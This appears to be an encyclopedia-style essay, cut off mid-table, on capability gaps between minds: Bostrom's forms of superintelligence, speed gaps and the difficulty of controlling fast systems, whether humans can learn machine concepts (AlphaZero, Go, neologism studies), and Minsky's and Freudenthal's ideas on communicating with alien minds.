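# Relations between much more capable and much less capable intelligences

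## What is a much more capable intelligence, and which cases can be studied?

A much more capable intelligence is an agent, or a society acting together, that far exceeds another in speed, depth of understanding, knowledge or power to act. The difference between the two is a capability gap. People have debated such gaps in relation to animals, isolated peoples, possible extraterrestrial societies and, since the 1960s, machines that might outthink their makers. In each case they ask much the same questions about what the two parties can say to each other, what harm the stronger does without meaning to, and when it may rightly intervene in the weaker one's affairs.

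Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet whether any survive this century depends mostly on human decisions about forests, farmland and hunting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machine minds, that humankind would be in the same position relative to a machine far more intelligent than people. An earlier essay by Bostrom (2009), also titled *Superintelligence*, attributes human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth, and includes social organisation and accumulated technical knowledge among the products of brains. That explanation seems right for the species but is much less clear for a single person, who would have no power over a gorilla without tools, companions or anything learned from others.

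### Speed, numbers, quality, knowledge and power

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy". The criticism is fair, because the definition doesn't specify by how much, or in how many domains, the mind must exceed humans. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos gives an example with twenty domains, in which the superintelligence beats a human in all but three. He contrasts this with a "savant", a system far ahead of people in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator is a savant in this sense. It is unclear at what point a savant that gained more domains would become a superintelligence.

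Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes in full. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

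The distinction between speed and quality is older than Bostrom's book. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and suspected that the strong kind would be something else. He doubted that a dog whose mind had been sped up enormously would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of its own time. One objection, from the reading-group discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, is that a person can in principle work through any computation by hand, following the steps of a Turing machine (an idealised computer), so quality might come down to speed. That is true in principle, but the distinction still matters for two parties who have to deal with each other in finite time. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, puts the upper estimate for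 the human brain at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. At one operation per second, a person with a pencil would need about three billion years to reproduce one second of another person's brain activity, and might not understand any of it at the end.

Adding workers speeds up a job only if the work can be divided among them. Anders Sandberg (2018) gives two standard examples in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the consequences of ever faster computing. One worker adding up 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row, while 512 workers who sum the numbers in pairs, and then keep summing the results in pairs, finish in ten rounds. But extra workers help little in plotting the paths of three bodies that pull on each other, because every position depends on the one before. If a tenth of a job has to be done step by step, adding workers can make the whole job no more than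 ten times faster, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Working in groups also requires coordination, which takes humans a great deal of effort. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) points out that people can compute far more than they can communicate, so most of what a person works out is never shared, whereas computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. In *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, one participant claims from his own unpublished counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. The counts are weak evidence and can't show whether the fall came from coordination problems or from a shortage of easy discoveries, but if they are even roughly right, advances have grown far more slowly than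 the number of scientists.

Intelligences can also differ in knowledge, which is not one of Bostrom's three forms. He uses the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands to argue that human achievement owes much to a mental architecture better than that of other animals, and not only to membership of one vast collective. On that view, a member of such a band and a graduate in a large city have the same mental architecture but have learned different things.

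What an intelligence can do also depends on its power to act. Sotos separates the "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it changes the world. Great harm does not require great intelligence. An asteroid has none and can end a civilisation, and snakes kill about a hundred thousand people a year. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but with the Soviet security apparatus he could kill a million people in two years. Sotos remarks that he could not have done so in Switzerland. Vinge would reply that a good enough mind does not stay disconnected for long. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and has little doubt that the prisoner would get out. Sotos concedes part of this by counting words as a peripheral system, which means that any machine able to talk to people already has one. His better point is that carrying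 out a plan can take a long time, however quickly the planner thought of it. A plan that needs seven billion doses of something must wait until somebody has manufactured them.

The five often do not occur together. Companies and the scientific community do many things that no individual can, yet Bostrom's 1997 paper does not count them as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A state with aircraft, vaccines and satellite maps can overwhelm a small society even if none of the state's citizens thinks any better than the society's members.

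### What a gap in speed does

Speed is the easiest of the five to quantify. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, a reply that takes a person one minute takes about seven days. Bostrom writes that such a mind could finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In a passage quoted by the blogger Milan in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he also describes it watching a friend's teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours, although a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would be an hour and a quarter at this speed.

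A very fast mind could perhaps finish a thesis in mathematics quickly, but one that required bacteria to grow would take as long as ever. Sandberg explains why speed helps a mind less in dealing with the physical world than in thinking. In each of the mind's very short moments, only a little light or sound reaches its sensors, so the world looks dim and noisy, and its motors and limbs respond long after the command. Communication over long distances also seems slower. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is eleven minutes to a mind at 10,000 times human speed, so very fast minds in different cities would find each other slow to reply.

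A difference in speed first makes control difficult for the slower party. Late corrections make a boat swing from side to side, and Sandberg notes that a controller that falls too far behind what it is tracking can become "worse than useless". He calls the difference in speed between a process and whoever has to control it a "cybernetic gap". An "ethical gap" is the difference between the speed of computation and the speed at which people can decide what the computation should aim for. Better instruments may narrow a cybernetic gap but do little for an ethical one, because people still need just as long to think a question over and argue about it.

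Financial markets are his best observed case. Trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, and human traders could no longer compete on speed. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and the oil price jumped. Checking what the message meant would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, acting on the truth alone was no longer profitable. Exchanges have automatic circuit breakers, but these stop only the kinds of event that someone described in advance.

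Differences in speed also make shared decisions harder, because the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange. This gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with other fast systems and keep human contact to a minimum. Models are often said to do professional tasks about a hundred times faster than people, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that this figure counts only the machine's running time and leaves out the hours people spend specifying the task and checking the result. Removing those hours would speed up the work but leave nobody checking it. Speed can also constrain shared decisions without AI. In Sandberg's starkest example, a missile takes about thirty minutes between Moscow and Washington, long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi.

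His paper is conceptual, and the trading programs in it are fast but narrow, so they are poor evidence of how a fast general mind would treat a slow one. A fast digital mind might not be bothered by waiting for a human, since it could pause between replies. But it could still do a week's worth of thinking in the minute a human had to think. A rule can narrow this gap in speed if the slower party is able to enforce it. A stock exchange, for example, can impose a delay on every trader, though no comparable rule would enable a dog to follow a proof.

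### Four kinds of case

Nobody has observed a general superintelligence or an extraterrestrial society, so most of the evidence comes from gaps of other sorts.

| Case | Where the gap lies | What people have observed | What the analogy cannot carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and animals | Quality of thought, knowledge, coordination, power | A long record of hunting, farming, taming, research and conservation | Animals did not make humans and could not set terms beforehand |
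| States and isolated peoples | Power, immunity to disease, information; none in intelligence | Contacts, epidemics, policies of leaving people alone | Anything about unequal minds |
| Humans and extraterrestrial societies | Unknown; most arguments assume knowledge and power | Nothing | Any claim about actual motives or conduct |
| Humans and superintelligent AI | By definition, quality in nearly all domains; probably speed and numbers as well | Only today's uneven systems | Today's systems do not show how a general gap would work |

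Animals offer the widest gap in quality of thought that anyone can study. The comparison with humans and AI fails in one respect, which gives Bostrom some hope, because people "get to make the first move". Gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose what AI to build and what to train it on, and can try to settle its aims before it becomes more capable than they are. It is uncertain whether they can do this well, but an argument that infers humanity's fate directly from the gorilla's ignores the possibility.

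The second row needs the most care because isolated peoples are as intelligent as everyone else. They differ from the states around them in power, in immunity and in what each side knows about the other. Sotos attributes the fall of the Aztec civilisation to smallpox and rightly notes that the virus had no intelligence, though his account leaves out a good deal of war and politics. We can therefore learn from contact with isolated peoples what new diseases and overwhelming force do to a society, and what mistakes well-meaning outsiders make, but not how a more intelligent mind would deal with a less intelligent one.

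Extraterrestrial societies are useful for a different reason. To reason about them, people have to state their assumptions about a stronger party without relying on what they know about human or animal nature. No one has observed such a society, so an argument about one is only as good as its premises.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The last row is the only one where the gap is changing from month to month. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that leading systems match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk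 took this to show that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about twenty hours of practice. One reader objected that they also have seventeen years of other experience. The proof is a claim until other mathematicians have checked it. Even if it holds, Bostrom's definition supports LeCun, because it requires superiority in nearly every domain.

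Researchers call the pattern "jagged intelligence". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the term as an irregular boundary between what AI can and cannot do. A new test from Google DeepMind and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis shows the pattern in office work. It sets 200 tasks that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours, such as checking the plans of a five-storey building for doors and windows that do not match. According to *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish news report, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met a weighted average of 56.6% of the hardest criteria, which does not mean that it completed 56.6% of the projects without a fault.

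Users who like the newest models describe the same unevenness. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, rates Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind them on parts of many tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. People are still more capable than machines at physical household work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

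For now, whether humans or AI systems are more capable depends on the task, and neither is as far ahead of the other as humans are of ants. People disagree about how long this will last. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away, though researchers have not agreed on what would count as superintelligence.

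## Are there ideas that a less capable mind could never be taught?

No one can teach a dog to follow a proof. Thinkers disagree about whether some possible mind could have thoughts that humans could likewise never understand. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Colin McGinn think some truths may be permanently beyond human understanding. If Deutsch is right, a more capable party could in time explain its reasons to a less capable one, which could then judge them for itself. Otherwise, the less capable party might have to take some of those reasons on trust.

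Finding an idea is usually much harder than learning it. Most people who use calculus could not have invented it. So a less capable mind's failure to think of an idea is weak evidence that it couldn't learn the idea from a good teacher.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch calls a mind that can understand anything explicable a universal explainer, and he defends the idea in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. His argument in *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has the right program, enough memory and enough time. A laptop can do whatever a supercomputer does, only more slowly and until its memory runs out. Deutsch holds that the human brain is universal in this sense, so its hardware can be worse than another mind's only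 in speed and memory.

He then argues that people can make up both shortfalls. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. A passage from his book, quoted in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, compares computers to pencil and paper, which have helped people understand the world for centuries. Even if some thoughts needed a special part of the brain, such as one for mathematical insight or for love, Deutsch argues that a device could replace it, because the part only exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. A person born without that part could use a device that worked out the same signals.

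He concludes that no mind could be to us as we are to ants. Another mind might be much faster and know much more, but a suitably equipped human could have any thought it had.

Patel objects that 21 to 24% of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could really learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could. Brain damage aside, he thinks a difficulty this common must come from what people have learned and what they want enough to work for, which he calls software. An English speaker who never gets round to learning Mandarin has no defect that prevents it. Deutsch may well be right, but the differences between people are small compared with the gap between a person and an ant, so his reply does little to show that human understanding has no upper limit.

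### Rees and McGinn

Rees argues that just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, there may be aspects of reality that human brains cannot understand. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) makes the same argument using Euclidean geometry, which no primate except humans can understand, and adds that human brains evolved to cope with a human-scale environment.

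Deutsch replies that accepting such a limit means going back to a belief in magic, because nobody could explain part of the world. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, finds Rees's view more scientific, because natural selection shaped human beings to reproduce and not to understand black holes. The charge of magic seems to fail, since an eclipse has a good explanation even though no dog will ever follow it. Rees's comparison with chimpanzees shows that some minds have limits of this kind, but it leaves open whether human minds do. Chimpanzees have no written language or mathematics and have never tried to understand quantum theory, whereas people at least know what many of their unsolved problems are.

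McGinn gave the best-known account of cognitive closure in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to a concept if it cannot form that concept however long it studies. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to form concepts that a rat cannot. McGinn's main human example is the link between the brain and consciousness. Through introspection, people know their experiences but learn nothing about brain cells. When they examine brains, they find cells and signals but never an experience. McGinn concludes that humans have no way to form a concept of whatever connects the two.

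One objection is that scientists often arrive at concepts of things they can neither perceive nor find by introspection, such as the electromagnetic field, because those concepts explain what they observe. McGinn thinks that explaining physical observations will only produce more physical concepts, which seems close to assuming what he wants to prove. Deutsch's answer on consciousness, reported in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, is that nothing "worth understanding" will remain a mystery for ever, but this is a statement of confidence rather than an argument.

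Neither side can settle the matter with an example. A participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* points out that if humans cannot think of something, no human can produce it as evidence. People working on a problem also cannot tell whether it is one they could never solve or just a very hard one.

### Where the computer analogy breaks down

A universal computer can run any program loaded into it, but nobody can load a program into a brain. Learners have to discover an idea, or build it up from words, examples and practice, using concepts they already have. Participants in the same forum discussion observe that a truly universal machine would need unlimited memory, which no brain has. They add that people cannot wipe their brains and start again, so some inborn way of organising language or perception might constrain them permanently.

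Lifespan limits how long an explanation a person can follow. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would read about seven billion words. If the shortest explanation of an idea ran to seventy billion words, a computer could process it, but no one person could read it. Many readers could divide it among themselves, but none of them would have followed the whole. Whether a person could be taught any important truth therefore depends largely on whether every such truth has a reasonably short explanation. Explanations often get shorter as generations of teachers improve them, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

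Deutsch guesses that someone could in principle install a human intellect in an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, because an ape's brain has enough memory. Yet nobody can teach an ape quantum theory, so if he is right, something other than universal hardware must make the difference. Deutsch thinks it is creativity, the ability to make new explanations, which he regards as a program that humans have and other animals lack.

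Patel tests this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, apparently trying out a guess. If cats have a little creativity, people might have much more and still have a limited amount. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes supply a program sophisticated enough to work in surroundings that are new to the cat, and that this involves no creativity. His whole case depends on a mind having either full creativity or none, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

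The argument also fails if it relies on better hardware, at least if the question is about teaching. One forum participant grants that he might come to understand anything if someone gradually added to his brain. But he doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now, just as he could not have explained the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. A more capable party that has to rebuild its pupil to get an idea across is not teaching. On this reading, Deutsch and McGinn need not disagree, since McGinn's claim is about a mind as it is and Deutsch's is about what that mind could become.

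### Stating, using, checking and grasping

Learning an idea can mean several things. A pupil may be able to state Pythagoras's theorem without knowing how to use it. A carpenter may use it every day to cut rafters. Anyone with a ruler can check it on a few triangles. To understand why it holds, a person has to follow a proof as well as read it.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. A participant in the forum discussion says he could probably work out a very large value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, if he had endless time and paper. But he would have no feeling for what the answer meant. Horgan thinks most physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics. They can state the theory, build lasers with it and confirm its predictions with great accuracy, but they can't make sense of it. Deutsch says he can, and he accepts the many-worlds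 interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this compelling.

A less capable mind can sometimes check a claim without following the reasons for it, so it may be able to rely on much that it does not grasp. Rees and Deutsch disagree about what such a mind could grasp, which is harder to test than what it can use, check or follow. The experiments on learning from machines mostly measure whether learners can use what they are taught.

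### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the program that were new to people and teach them to four of the world's best players.

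The researchers first had to find the ideas inside AlphaZero. When the program considers a position, it compares many possible continuations and prefers one. At each step of a continuation, the activity in a given layer of its neural network is a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. The product v · z then measures something the preferred continuation has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to leave out whatever was irrelevant. They treated each such v as a concept.

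This produced many candidate concepts, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. To select the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did.

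The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. One player went from none out of twelve to five, while another solved only one more than before. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

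That result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If the lessons had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway.

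Individual puzzles give a better idea of what the players learned. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. That seemingly trivial pawn move exposes the black king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

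*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, also describes a failure. In a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson without understanding a finer point of the plan behind it. After the lesson, the same player failed a new puzzle on the same concept. The researchers could not fully state the concepts either, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture them.

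They suggest that some of the difference comes from habit. Chess players learn rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned such rules, and it had no reason to win quickly or to choose a safe move for fear of making a mistake later. Deutsch would expect people to overcome a difference in habits. But AlphaZero can also calculate far more than a person can, and teaching can't give a person that ability.

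### How machine strategies spread among people

Go offers a much larger sample. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available the following year.

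Professional players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and they became better at it. Before 2016, the first move in a game to depart from every recorded sequence lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1.

To test whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody could have prepared for. So the players seem to have learned something more general than a list of moves. However, this evidence comes from historical records, not an experiment, so other changes in how professionals train may have contributed.

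Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,155 people, reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. Each player made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy, which most people avoid, was to accept early losses in order to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers set up thirty groups, each with five successive generations of eight players, and let every generation after the first learn from the one before. In half of the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks in the time a person needed for six.

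Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of the fifteen groups it survived to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Between 30 and 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed groups described the strategy in writing.

The learners could see earlier players' scores but not which players were machines, and 90% of the first generation to learn from others chose to copy a machine. In a computer simulation of the same process, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random. This suggests that a less capable party needs some way to recognise who is better before it can learn from them, which is harder in the many subjects that have no score.

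### New words for machine concepts

The strategy in this experiment can be stated in one sentence of plain English, but other machine concepts may not be. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words for each other's concepts. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, and according to the paper, nobody has yet understood the idea behind it.

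Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one trial, they trained a word to call for varied answers. Google's model Gemma, asked to guess a number from one to nine, nearly always said five or seven, so that even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Adding the new word to the request made its guesses much more varied. In another trial, they trained a word on the answers that Gemma had rated highest. When they used this word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

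Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any new concept at greater length, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to think with. Anyone who had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house" would never get as far as "houseboat". This is a good reason to want new words, though it mostly concerns convenience. They concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word helps only if people are already close to understanding the concept. Their trials show that a model can respond to a new word, but did not test whether any person learned a concept from one.

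A later experiment shows that a word can mean something very different to a model than it does to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a word that made a version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack". They call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", a word that affects the model's behaviour in a way people would not have guessed.

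### Why a board game cannot settle the question

AlphaZero is far ahead of people at chess, but the gap is modest in other respects. Both play to win on the same board, by the same rules, and they share many ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in the program's network, although it never saw a human game. The grandmasters therefore had a great deal to build on. They were also among the best learners available, and the researchers had already selected concepts that another learner, though a program, could pick up.

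Teaching might not work when the gap in ability is large and general. The more capable mind's ideas might concern things the other has never noticed, or depend on thousands of other ideas it also lacks. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, machines brought lasting benefits only when their discoveries were hard to find but not too hard to pass on. They note that the discoveries of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, have not yet given people new intuitions. Biologists can use its predictions without learning to predict the way it does.

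These studies count against sweeping pessimism, because people learned things from machines that they had almost never found for themselves. They give much less support to Deutsch's claim, which covers every possible idea. Failures would also be hard to interpret. A grandmaster who misses a concept after studying four examples may need forty, or a better teacher. Evidence that an idea is closed to people would require a machine that demonstrably used the idea, and something like decades of failure by many able teachers and pupils.

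## Could two very unequal minds come to share a language?

AlphaZero and the grandmasters who learned from it already had the chessboard in common. Two minds that developed separately and differ greatly in intelligence might have no such shared point of reference. Without some shared way of referring to things, they could hardly teach each other or bargain. The researcher Katja Grace argues that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them.

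Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was more hopeful about aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people and aliens could converse if both wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. He based this on two principles, which he called economics and sparseness.

### Minsky's two principles

Minsky's economics principle starts from the fact that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials. He therefore expects every intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes, goals and the procedures it has learned. The argument is clearest for objects. A scene with fifty features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features. A mind that stored each scene whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it groups features into objects, it can recognise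 a predator in a place it has never been. Minsky adds that a general intelligence must be able to use a finished thought as part of a new one, much as a sentence can contain a clause. He suspects that nouns, verbs and clauses come from these needs, in which case alien languages would have something like them.

In *The Contact Hypothesis*, the anthropologist Reed Riner agrees that contact is possible but notes that Minsky seems to equate intelligence with the use of symbols. If intelligence means using symbols, the principle is true by definition, but we would still not know whether a creature could build a radio telescope without them.

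According to the sparseness principle, some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every searching mind will find them. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow explored this by writing down the smallest possible Turing machines in turn and watching what each did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything more interesting all did a kind of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A machine that did something similar to counting, but not the same, would need to be far more complicated, so Minsky thinks a growing mind would find ordinary counting long before it found an alternative.

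Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and after all the repairs the result is ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed. If someone declares 139 and 145 to be the same number, 6 becomes zero and 4 plus 5 makes 3. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That is a little unfair, since people use a similar system for the hours on a clock, but it can't be used to count a flock of sheep.

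Sparseness might also explain how two people come to mean the same thing by a word such as "green". If two meanings fit every use of the word, one will probably be much more complicated than the other, and both people will have arrived at the simpler one first.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and the experiment was small. It covered only the smallest machines and used one format for writing rules. Other behaviour might have appeared first in another format. Lengthening a string is also far from arithmetic. More important for very unequal minds, Minsky concedes that his arguments may hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings. He thinks communication with minds far beyond that stage may be infeasible, though they might still keep track of space and time in ways we would recognise. Sparseness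 could therefore give two unequal minds a few ideas to start from, but we can't tell from it how much more they could build on those ideas.

### Messages built on mathematics

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed LINCOS, an artificial language for messages to aliens that begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social matters. Such a message might open with one pulse, a new signal, one pulse, a second new signal and two pulses. After enough sums like this, a receiver who knows arithmetic can work out that the first signal means "plus" and the second "equals". The sender could then show two characters setting each other sums, with one signal after every right answer and another after every wrong one. But the receiver might take the signal for a right answer to mean "correct", "well done" or "your turn is over", and would need many more examples to decide. Minsky expects sparseness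 to help Freudenthal's project, but to fail at some point because complicated things have too many variations.

A sender who could see the receiver's guesses could correct them. This is hardly possible between stars because each exchange would take hundreds or thousands of years, as Guillermo Lemarchand points out in *Counting on Beauty* (2008). Two unequal minds in the same room would not have that delay.

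In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and its investigators, so it depends on their bodies and societies as well as on nature. Intelligent creatures in a dark ocean, for example, might know a great deal about currents and pressure but nothing about stars, and their science might share no questions with ours. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, used to think that science would have to be the same everywhere. According to *5 Quirky Questions For Alien Hunters* (2018), Rescher and other philosophers persuaded him that it might not be, and that even binary code might fail as a basis for communication.

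Lemarchand answers that people need to understand only those aliens who build radio or laser transmitters, and that anyone who builds one must share some of our ways of thinking. The physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, suggests that technology might arise without theory. People brewed beer and smelted iron for thousands of years before chemistry explained either. A radio transmitter seems much harder to invent without theory, so its builders probably would share some of our ways of thinking, though perhaps only about the physics of transmitters.

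Rescher compares alien science to the human science of the remote future, which he thinks is also inaccessible to us now. The comparison may help his opponents. A physicist from 1700 could not understand a modern paper on semiconductors, but could probably learn the subject from a patient teacher in a few years.

Riner looks for evidence in dealings between human societies. On the Pacific coast of North America, feasts and gifts linked more than thirty chiefdoms whose languages came from seven families. These peoples had the same kind of mind, so their success shows only what strangers can achieve when neither is more intelligent. The same limitation applies to a role-play at a conference in 2000, in which a human team and a team of people playing an alien artificial intelligence managed a simple dialogue by text within fifty minutes.

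### Different lives, different meanings

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On a common reading, his point is that words get their meaning from activities that speakers share, such as promising or apologising, and a lion takes part in none of these. The remark seems too strong when applied to talk of hunger and danger, which lions know as well as we do. It is more plausible for things that matter to lions but not to people.

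In his essay on bats, Thomas Nagel argues that a person could learn every physical fact about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat. This gap in experience need not prevent communication. A bat that could talk could still tell a person where a moth was, just as people blind from birth can discuss colours with people who see them.

Michael Timothy Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, argues that having very different lives would make it harder to share a language. A listener works out what someone means by finding a reason for what they do, assuming that they see the world much as the listener does. Someone who sees a stranger running after a bus and shouting assumes that the stranger wants it to stop. This works only if both have similar experiences and similar compulsions, Bennett's term for things such as hunger and pain.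 People might misread the signals of a mind with very different compulsions. They might also not notice the signals at all, because people tend to ignore whatever is irrelevant to their own needs.

People disagree about how different two minds can be before it stops making sense to talk of communication between them. Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that the weather performs computations as sophisticated as those of a brain, and calls it an alien intelligence. He thinks that "robust concepts" can survive translation between minds that are not too far apart. The concept of excitement, for example, may carry over to dogs, but perhaps not to the weather. Minsky, asked earlier about storms and streams, said that if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours, it makes no sense to use the same word. That seems right, at least for questions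 about language, since there is no evidence that storms try to communicate.

### Why a compressed message looks like noise

Bennett also argues that the better a sender compresses a message, the more it looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. This argument would apply even if both parties had similar needs.

A weather station that reports each day as calm, rain, fog or storm could use two digits for every day, or save space by giving more common weather shorter codes.

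| Weather | Share of days | Plain code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Fog | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Storm | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |
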